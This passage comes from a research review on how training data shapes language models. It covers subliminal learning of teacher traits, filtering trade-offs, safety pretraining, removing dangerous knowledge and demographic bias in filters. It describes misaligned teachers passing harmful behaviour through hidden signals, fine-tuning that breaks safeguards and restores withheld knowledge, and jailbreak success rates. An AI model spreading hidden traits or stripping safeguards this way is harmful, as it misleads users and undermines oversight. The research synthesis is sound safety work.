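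Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that a student model trained on numbers written by a teacher model named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12 percent of the time. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the team had removed numbers with negative associations.

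### How can numbers carry a preference?

The instruction about owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher is likely to write. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced the effect to a few positions in the text, where teachers with different favourites would have written different tokens. When researchers left those positions out of training, most of the effect disappeared.

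A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains why the student would pick up the preference along with the numbers. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and training then moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$ that makes it favour owls. If the student is then trained to copy the teacher's output on any prompts, the easiest way for it to do so is to move its parameters in a similar direction, because the two models started in the same place.

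For a simple squared-error version, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the number prompts change with the parameters. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, so one small training step moves the student by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

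The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. Since $\Delta$ was the direction that made owls more likely, moving in that direction makes them more likely in the student too. In a model with different starting parameters, training on the same numbers would change parameters that have nothing to do with owls.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only one step and doesn't guarantee that the two models stay aligned over thousands. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's parameters changed, but the owl teacher only received an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a possible explanation for how an instruction could work too. An instruction has much the same effect as adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity,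 and the student learns to produce a similar pattern. Part of that pattern is specific to each model, which would explain why the preference passes less easily between different models.

### How robust is it?

For a while, subliminal learning looked as if it might be a quirk of one training method. Most of the experiments on open models use LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead. The effect also depended on the wording around the question: one student model named wolves in 50 percent of its answers when the prompt began with the standard introduction used in training, but in only 13 percent when the introduction was missing. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

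The title now looks too strong. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a cat-loving teacher and adjusted the training speed for each setup. With 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest possible add-on named cats 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully trained student. Fully trained students also picked up the preference when given much more data. These are best-case figures, because the team reported whichever training speed gave the strongest preference. But they suggest that a common precaution, restricting how much fine-tuning can change a model, makes this problem worse.

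The condition that both models share a starting point has also softened. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models that exist in several versions, trained from different random starting parameters or on the same data in a different order. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers:

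| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is well above chance, so the models don't need to share a starting point, but sharing one makes an enormous difference. This suggests the risk is greatest when a company fine-tunes one copy of its base model and trains another copy on the output. Text on the open web comes from many different models, so hidden preferences in it should mostly be weak, and the loss of rare material is probably the bigger concern there.

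Nearly all of this research is about trivial traits, such as a favourite animal. Nobody yet knows how well a complicated trait, such as a willingness to deceive, would pass from one model to another in realistic training.

### What a record of origin can do

Quality filters assess the text on a page, but they can miss faults that are obvious to a reader. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied tools that website owners use to feed endless nonsense to AI crawlers, and found a page of this nonsense in FineWeb, a widely used training dataset. The dataset's language filter had rated the page as English with 98.5 percent confidence. Filters like FineWeb's remove most of this material (the researchers' reconstruction kept 3 percent of it), and a better filter could presumably remove more.

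A better filter wouldn't remove the owl preference from the number lists, because any single list could just as well have come from a model with no favourite animal. The preference lies only in slight tendencies across thousands of lists. Tang and colleagues found that in some small models, the frequencies of the numbers carried much of the preference. A developer could look for unusual frequencies, but would need numbers from an unbiased copy of the same model for comparison. That requires knowing which model wrote the data.

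A useful provenance record would name the model that wrote the text (the teacher), the base model it came from, the instructions it received and the data used to fine-tune it. A developer could then avoid training a model on text written by a closely related model, or find and delete everything a teacher had written if that teacher later turned out to be misaligned. The record wouldn't reveal the misalignment, so someone would still have to test the teacher. Even a test may not be enough, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with equally strong preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference.

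Companies can keep such records for data they generate themselves. Web pages almost never come with them, but crawls have dates, and a page that Common Crawl saved before 2022 is very unlikely to contain chatbot text. Shumailov and colleagues expect these older crawls to become more valuable for that reason, though a model trained only on them would lack information about later events.

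## Can removing bad data make a model worse?

Developers of language models discard most of the text they download. There is good evidence that this kind of filtering raises test scores, but its effect on behaviour is less clear. In several experiments, removing offensive text made a model harder to correct later.

### What filtering gains

To compare filters fairly, *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) varies only the data, using one training recipe for each model size. Li, Fang and colleagues collected 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Their main score combines 22 tasks and runs from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect answers.

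Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 27.5 when trained on web text cleaned with simple rules. The score rose to 30.2 when a small classifier also picked out pages resembling answers to instructions or simple forum explanations. Instead choosing the pages that other pages were most likely to link to lowered the score from 27.5 to 26.1. With 7-billion-parameter models, replacing the classifier's examples of good text with Wikipedia articles lowered the score from 41.0 to 35.7.

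The team's final dataset keeps 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it, with some added code and mathematics, scored 64 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent but took 6.6 times as much compute to train.

FineWeb-Edu, a set of 1.3 trillion tokens selected for educational content, also did fairly well. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 140 billion of its tokens scored 38.7 on the 22 tasks, compared with 36.9 for RefinedWeb, which was cleaned only by rules and deduplication. So filtering can save a lot of compute, but these tests measure knowledge and reasoning, and a model could do well on them and still produce insulting text.

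### Good writing can be toxic

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested quality and toxicity filters separately. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4 and the Pile, a dataset drawn from 22 sources. Their quality filter removed pages that didn't resemble Wikipedia, books or a few selected websites. Their toxicity filter removed pages that Perspective, a widely used classifier, rated as likely to be profane, insulting or threatening.

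Quality filtering left less text to train on, but it improved the models' answers to questions. It also made them produce more toxic text. Toxicity filtering reduced toxic output but made the answers worse. It also made the models worse at recognising toxic text, even after the team fine-tuned every model on labelled examples. That is a drawback for websites that use language models to moderate comments.

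Books help explain why quality filtering increased toxicity. They were the most readable of the Pile's sources and also the most toxic. A good novel can contain insults, sex and violence, so a filter that favours text resembling books will keep some of that material.

Perspective, which was trained on comments from online forums, also rates some harmless text as toxic, so part of the damage may come from deleting harmless pages. It makes this mistake more often for some groups of writers than for others.

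### Adding 4chan on purpose

If toxic text helps a model recognise toxicity, it might also make the model easier to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. They trained billion-parameter models on C4 and added 4chan posts in steps of 5 percent, up to 25 percent of the data, with two models for each mixture. They kept the amount of clean text from C4 the same, so a shortage of it couldn't explain any harm.

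The team then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was to add a prompt asking for respectful answers. Another, DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. A third, steering, finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, and pushes the activity away from toxicity while the model writes.

The table compares models trained on data that was either 0 or 10 percent 4chan posts. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 using ToxiGen, a set of prompts mostly about minority groups. Prediction loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better for both measures.

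| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Training on 4chan posts made the uncorrected model more toxic, but every correction worked better on it than on the clean model. With only weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model was with strong steering, and its predictions worsened much less.

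The 4chan model's advantage is clearest when steering is mild. The 2.6 in the last row overstates this advantage, because strong steering damaged the 4chan model's predictions more than the clean model's. Comparing rows with similar losses is fairer. Medium steering on the 4chan model (loss 2.85) did far better on ToxiGen than strong steering on the clean one (2.88), but on a second set of prompts the 4chan model was slightly more toxic, at 14.3 against 13.3.

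Steering worked best with 10 percent 4chan text. With more, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the clean model. With DPO, 15 percent did slightly better than 10 percent on ToxiGen and slightly worse on the other prompts. Li and colleagues don't recommend 10 percent as a general rule, since their models and datasets were small.

They also tried 200 prompts designed to break through the models' safeguards. With strong steering, 46 percent succeeded against the clean model and 38.5 percent against the 4chan model. The difference of 15 prompts could easily be due to chance.

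### Entangled features

Why would more toxic text make toxicity easier to remove? Li and colleagues think the answer lies in how a model stores concepts, or features. Researchers can often represent a feature as a direction in the model's internal activity. A model has more features than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, the team defines its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

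$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\lvert v_i\cdot v_j\rvert.$$

A value of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it shares a line with another feature. Suppose the directions for toxicity and medicine overlap by 0.9. Pushing the model's activity one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.9 units away from medicine, so steering would damage its answers about health. If the overlap were 0.1, the same push would do little harm.

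Some overlap is unavoidable. Take $N$ directions in $M$ dimensions, with $N>M$, and put all their inner products in a table. The entries on the diagonal are all 1, so the eigenvalues of the table add up to $N$. At most $M$ of them are above zero, so their squares add up to at least $N^2/M$. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total, and $N$ of that comes from the diagonal. The average squared overlap between different features is therefore at least

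$$\frac{N^2/M-N}{N(N-1)}=\frac{N-M}{M(N-1)}.$$

With three features in two dimensions this gives 1/4, so at least one pair must overlap by 0.5 or more. The best arrangement puts the three lines 60 degrees apart.

The formula doesn't determine which features overlap most, so the team trained a tiny model with 12 features and four dimensions, and made some features rarer than others in the data. The rare features were more entangled than the common ones, and the difference shrank as the team added examples of the rare ones. If large models work the same way, removing nearly all toxic text would leave their representation of toxicity entangled with unrelated concepts.

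To check this in the billion-parameter models, the team trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell toxic text from harmless text using a model's internal activity. They trained one on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the parts that carry information between words. In the model trained with 25 percent 4chan posts, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average. The increase is small, but steering uses only the best 30 heads, and this model had more heads with high accuracy. Toxicity was therefore easier to detect in the 4chan model, but this isn't direct evidence that it overlapped less with other features, which the team measured only in the tiny model.

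### Rewriting instead of deleting

Developers can also teach a model about abuse by rewriting abusive posts instead of keeping them as they are. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and had another model rewrite many of the harmful ones. A page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains racist violence to a child. They turned the worst pages into conversations where an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into short moral lessons.

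The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different data mixtures, then gave each the same safety training. After this training, the models they compared refused nearly all harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which were unrelated to safety, and tested them again.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
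| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model less safe than training on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that the model had never learned how to respond to harmful material. This doesn't justify keeping raw abuse in the training data, because the best model in the table learned about harmful subjects from explanations and refusals, which also gave it examples of good behaviour.

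The timing of these additions also matters. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on safe pages and added the rewritten pages and refusals at the start, after 20 percent of pretraining, after 60 percent, or not at all. Before any safety training, the models that started at 20 or 60 percent were the safest, and the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20 percent worked best.

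The best time changed when the team generated answers differently. In some versions, they had marked harmful pages with a warning label during pretraining. As the model wrote, their software dropped the possible continuations most likely to lead to that label. This worked best when the labels had been used from the start of pretraining, probably because the model had more time to learn what they meant.

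These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of timing, because a later start also meant fewer rewritten pages. But more rewritten text didn't consistently make the models safer, so the amount alone can't explain the results. The model trained only on safe pages also answered 6.0 percent of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7 percent for the model that had the additions from the start.

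### Does a large model need a filter at all?

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied filtering when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the *DataComp-LM* collection and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter, which required a few common English words, kept 50.4 percent of the sample. The strictest, the full *DataComp-LM* method, kept 2.1 percent.

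The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long the team trained it. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. This happened sooner in larger models.

A strict filter leaves so little text that the model has to train on the same pages repeatedly. Two percent of 670 million tokens is only about 14 million. To check whether this made the comparison unfair, the team trained a model on 100 million tokens of the most strictly filtered text, and the model trained on the unfiltered sample still did better.

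The larger the sample, the longer a model must train before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. A billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook one trained on the RefinedWeb version after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten through a sample of 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text never caught up on the largest sample.

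In one test, the team also added junk to the training data, in the form of extra web pages with the words on each page shuffled. These pages hurt small models, but with enough training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with them than without, even when there was several times as much shuffled text as real text. A shuffled page about Australia still has "Canberra" and "capital" on it, so a model can learn that the words belong together. The shuffled pages made the model worse at predicting the first word of a document, since nothing before that word could show whether the page was shuffled.

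The models learned almost nothing from random strings of letters, but larger models handled them better. One explanation is that a large model has enough capacity to process junk separately, while a small one has to use the same limited capacity for everything.

False statements are a different problem, because they appear in the same contexts as true ones. In the Canberra example, the best probability for the right answer was 75 percent. If a filter keeps a share $a$ of the correct sentences and a share $b$ of the wrong ones, it becomes

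$$\frac{0.75\,a}{0.75\,a+0.25\,b}.$$

This is higher than 75 percent only if $b$ is smaller than $a$. A filter based on spelling and style may remove half of each, so the probability stays the same and the model has fewer examples.

Mohri and colleagues think such errors are rare in Common Crawl. They searched for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini check them. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. But astronomy is an easy case, and the balance could be much worse on subjects where a government writes a large share of the text.

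### The forecast for the whole archive

Mohri and colleagues extend these trends to predict that training on the full 240 trillion tokens would beat training on their RefinedWeb version at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so four passes through the archive with that much compute would mean a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The forecast could be far off, because it extends results from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to an archive 24,000 times larger. Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to be useful when compute is limited.

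The larger limitation is that the study's main result is prediction loss on three collections of fairly clean text, supported by three small and noisy tests of general ability. The researchers didn't turn the models into assistants or check whether the models insulted people or helped with harmful requests. A model trained on unfiltered data could get better at both predicting textbooks and writing 4chan posts, so the study gives developers no reason to think that such data is safe.

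### Keeping a model ignorant

Developers sometimes want a model to know less. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that someone might misuse. Their strictest filter removed documents containing several terms from a list, about 8 percent of those in the main stage of pretraining. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered data. These models did about as well as chance on related but fairly harmless questions when given no answer choices, and the team found no loss of general ability.

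Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, so the team tried to restore the missing knowledge that way. Even after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, the filtered models remained well behind the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after pretraining are much weaker. In earlier studies, a few hundred steps of further training had usually broken them, and in this study even training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid them.

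But the filtered models could still use the information if it was in the prompt, so a model with a search tool could look up facts it had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues found that a safeguard added after pretraining could block this. None of the safeguards they tried worked when they both retrained the model and supplied the facts.

They also added documents full of false biology, expecting these to confuse the model further, but its scores often went up. The team suspects the documents made the model familiar enough with the subject to exploit weaknesses in the test. For example, always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the original questions right.

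Ten thousand training steps isn't much for a determined attacker with money. Finding good text to train on may be harder, since the team's collection, its test questions and similar sets for other subjects together cost more than $200,000 to make.

### Removing words instead of pages

Deleting a whole document to remove one dangerous paragraph can also discard useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked the medical words and phrases, and they replaced these with a placeholder.

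The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Token filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology, which is closely related to medicine, and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

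The model still tried to answer medical questions. One answer began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may therefore still need to learn to refuse, or it will confidently give people false answers.

After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. This may be surprising, since toxicity filtering made models worse at recognising toxic text. The model trained without medical documents did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

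Rathi and Radford suggest that a model only has to detect unfamiliar words to refuse medical questions. Insults often consist of familiar words, so the model has to judge how someone is using them. In a further test, the filtered models could tell medical text from other text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, which fits this explanation. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions but would have trouble making it refuse only some of them.

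### Knowledge and conduct

O'Brien and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why filtering worked for biology but backfired in Maini and colleagues' experiment. They distinguish knowledge from conduct, which they call "propensities". Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, and a model is unlikely to work it out without them. But a model needs no special facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. Even if it has never read an insult, it has the words to make one, just as an image generator can combine harmless objects into a violent scene.

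This is still a hypothesis, but the team has some direct evidence for it. In its own tests of the models from *Safety Pretraining*, the filtered ones weren't consistently harder to retrain for harmful behaviour. The current comparison is between models of different sizes, with different filters and tests. A better test would remove scientific text from one copy of a dataset and an equal amount of abusive text from another, train a model on each, and then give both models the same later training.

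The right filter therefore depends on the developer's goal. Removing specific knowledge before training withholds it more effectively than suppressing it later. For improving conduct, adding explanations and examples of good behaviour seems better than relying on deletion, which also fits the experiments with writing about AI. For raising general ability, the choice depends mainly on compute, because strict filters help when a developer can train on only a small part of the web and matter less as the developer can train on more of it.

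A quality filter that raises test scores can make a model more abusive, and a toxicity filter can remove the knowledge a moderator needs to recognise abuse. Withholding knowledge also affects people with good reasons to want it, such as doctors and vaccine researchers. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete model by adding the missing material to the filtered one, instead of training a second model from scratch.

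## Whose writing do the filters remove?

To build a filter, a developer has to decide what good or bad text looks like. People write differently depending on where they grew up, what they do for a living and whom they are addressing, so this decision also affects whose writing a model learns from. The filter is usually a list of banned words or a classifier trained on examples.

### Word lists

The makers of C4 removed every page containing a word from a list originally written to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the list and found that the list had removed 42 percent of the pages in African American English and 32 percent in what they call Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White-aligned English.

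Some of the banned words are slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves inoffensively. Filtering by a word list ignores who is speaking and whether a page abuses a group or just mentions it. Only 31 percent of the removed pages belonged to clusters that were largely sexual, while others concerned medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. But in a sample that the team read, only 22 percent of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were harmless, so most were the kind of page the list was meant to catch.

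Another list, Hatebase, targets hate speech. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied a version of it to Common Crawl. Its most frequent matches included "slave", "blacks" and "married to", so the list could flag a history lesson or a wedding announcement as hate speech.

The 42 percent figure is less reliable than it seems, because the software that identified the dialects was trained on tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 pages picked out by the same software. Even among the pages it rated most likely to contain the dialect, the speakers found features of it in only 23 percent. Many of the wrongly labelled pages were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The word list also isn't the main reason the dialect is so rare in C4. By the software's count, the dialect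 makes up 0.11 percent of pages before the list is applied and 0.07 percent after.

### Classifiers

OpenAI chose web pages for GPT-3 using a classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the classifier and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher.

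Each of these effects is small, but they add up. Suppose two schools are the same size. One is in an entirely urban county, in an area where 60 percent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. The other is in a county that is 80 percent rural, in an area where 15 percent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. The team's formula predicts that the urban school's articles will score about 11 percentage points higher. However, the formula explains only 14 percent of the differences between schools.

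Topic affected the scores more. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points. The scores had little to do with other ideas of quality. Unreliable news sites scored as well as reliable ones, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose creators had described themselves. A classifier that used Wikipedia as its example of good writing gave high scores to pages by composers and sopranos, and low scores to pages by wedding planners and dental assistants. One program for detecting English was 2.4 times as likely to remove East Asian sites as Northern European ones, partly because many Asian pages also contain text in another language. Individuals' pages generally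 did better than those of organisations, and the team found no significant link between a country's wealth and its websites' scores.

Image filters can have similar effects even when they don't look for offensive content. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined a filter that, like LAION's, relies on CLIP's caption-matching scores. The filter removed captions with LGBTQ+ terms more often than captions naming other groups. Among 11,000 pictures with a single face, those that software labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42 percent before filtering and by 64 percent afterwards. Such software can misjudge gender, and the team didn't train a model on the filtered pictures.

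*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why toxicity classifiers make mistakes. First, the people who label the training comments often don't know African American English and mistake it for abuse. Second, abusive comments often name the group they attack. If 60 of the 100 training comments containing "Muslim" are abusive, a classifier may learn to associate the word itself with abuse and give "I am Muslim" a high toxicity score.

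The kind of filter also affects which groups lose more mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that C4's word list removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men, while a quality classifier based on Wikipedia removed 12.7 percent for women and 15.1 percent for men. Part of the women's loss reflects subject matter, since the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed most often were pornographic actors.

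### The 2026 audit

The broadest comparison so far is *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026). The team took sentences from 102,727 English pages in Common Crawl, looked up the gender and birthplace of named people in Wikidata, and searched for words describing genders and nationalities.

They then ran four pretraining filters on the sentences: C4's word list, Hatebase, the toxicity classifier from the open dataset Dolma, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on text from banned Reddit communities. They also ran three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts or replies and block unsafe ones. For each group of people mentioned in the sentences, the table shows the share that each system flagged.

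| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-Guard (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

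The table doesn't support Stranisci and colleagues' conclusion that all the systems flag marginalised groups too often. Hatebase flagged transgender people less often than cisgender people, and the two classifiers used as filters flagged the two groups at almost the same rate. The gaps in the other four rows are large, but they aren't independent findings, because the guardrails tended to flag the same sentences as C4's word list.

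According to the paper, the table's rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they also don't show that C4's list removes three quarters of everything written about transgender people. This restriction alone can create a gap between groups. Suppose the list flags 48 of every 1,000 sentences about each group, and other filters flag a further 52 about cisgender people but only 14 about transgender people. The list would then account for 48 percent of the flagged sentences about cisgender people and 77 percent of those about transgender people, even though it flags both groups at the same rate.

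It is also unclear exactly which sentences the table is based on. They can't all have been flagged by at least one of the four filters, because the rates would then add up to at least 100 percent, and for cisgender people they add up to 77. They can't be a normal sample of the web either, since Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the same list removed only 1.6 to 4.2 percent of mentions of named people.

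The most extreme result was for sentences that mentioned Central America. C4's list flagged 99.3 percent of them and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9 percent, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1 percent. Rates so close to 100 percent may come from a batch of similar adult pages, and they are poor evidence of how these systems treat writing from the region.

### What people would have kept

Two linguistics students on internships read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes a drag queen in a film who seems to represent the activist Sylvia Rivera.

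This suggests that the systems make many mistakes, but it isn't an error rate for filtering in general. The team deliberately oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are the hard cases. The students agreed with each other 85 percent of the time, but since both kept most sentences, they would have agreed about 72 percent of the time by chance. They also saw each sentence without the page it came from, and a harmless sentence can come from a page that most developers would want to remove.

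Some of their reasons are debatable too, and two other annotators might well have decided differently. They would have kept an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad" because removing it might make sex workers less visible. They would have removed another escort's advertisement as racial objectification, although the sentence doesn't mention race.

The filters also missed a lot. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail classed between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. About a third of the sentences Llama-Guard classed as unsafe concerned privacy, which none of the four filters was built to detect.

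### Does the removal change the model?

Most of these audits examine only the dataset. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) states the usual concern, that removing minority writing can limit a model's ability to understand or write minority dialects. A few experiments have tested how filtering affects the model.

Xu and colleagues used several methods to make GPT-2 less toxic, then measured how well it predicted harmless tweets. One steering method raised perplexity (lower is better) to 2.1 times its original level on White-aligned English and to 4.3 times on tweets that mentioned minorities. The models also went off topic more when continuing tweets in African American English. These methods change a finished model, so the experiment shows the effects biased toxicity labels can have but doesn't test the removal of pretraining data.

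In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing pages that Perspective had scored as toxic. With the strictest filter, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries at a harmless prompt fell from 44 to 17 percent. The team also found that reducing toxicity made models worse at predicting text, especially text about marginalised groups or in their dialects. However, the strictest filter left only 22 percent of the pages. Training a model on a random 22 percent would show how much of the damage came from having less text overall.

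OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) provides the best evidence for images. OpenAI trained two image generators with identical settings, one on all its data and the other after removing violent and sexual pictures. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered one produced almost only men. The filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. That difference seems too small to explain the CEO result, so the filter may have removed more women from some kinds of picture than from others.

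Stranisci and colleagues didn't train a model on the filtered text in their 2026 audit. Nobody has yet linked the audit's flag rates to a model's behaviour, such as how a chatbot writes about transgender people.

### Could a filter do better?

Turning the filters off would bring back abuse aimed at the same groups. Deas and colleagues' annotators found that C4's word list had removed many texts that stereotyped Black speakers or were unsuitable for a model to write. They thought about a quarter of the remaining texts still stereotyped Black speakers, though they rarely agreed on which ones. They also thought 51 percent of the remaining texts with features of African American English were unlikely to be by native speakers. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. Keeping more of this material could teach a model a caricature.

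OpenAI kept its filter and gave the surviving pictures different weights in training. If $p(x)$ is how common a kind of picture is in the original data, and $p_f(x)$ how common it is after filtering, the weight is

$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p_f(x)}.$$

Suppose half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and the filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Dogs fall from a half to a third of the data, so each dog gets a weight of 1.5 and each cat 0.75 to restore the original balance. OpenAI estimated the weights with a classifier that predicted whether a picture came from the original or the filtered data. It deliberately made the classifier weak, because one that learned the filter's exact rule would give every surviving picture the same weight and correct nothing. Weighting reduced the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" to about 1 percent. But it only adjusts how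 much the surviving pictures count, so it can't bring back a kind of picture that the filter removed completely.

Developers can also train the filter differently. *Not Safe for All* (2026), which examines safety filters for image generators, tests training on equal amounts of six varieties of English. Some dialects have too little labelled text for this to be practical, so the paper also tests a method called GroupDRO. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a dialect that makes up 1 percent of the examples barely affects the result. GroupDRO instead minimises the highest group error, $\max_g L_g$, where $L_g$ is the average error on group $g$. The groups are the 12 combinations of the six varieties and two labels, toxic or harmless.

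GroupDRO still relies on correct labels. If annotators have marked friendly African American English as toxic, a classifier that repeats their mistake will appear accurate. Xu and colleagues suggest changing how people label such comments, though they warn this can cost more.

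## Why can a system discriminate when its data are accurate?

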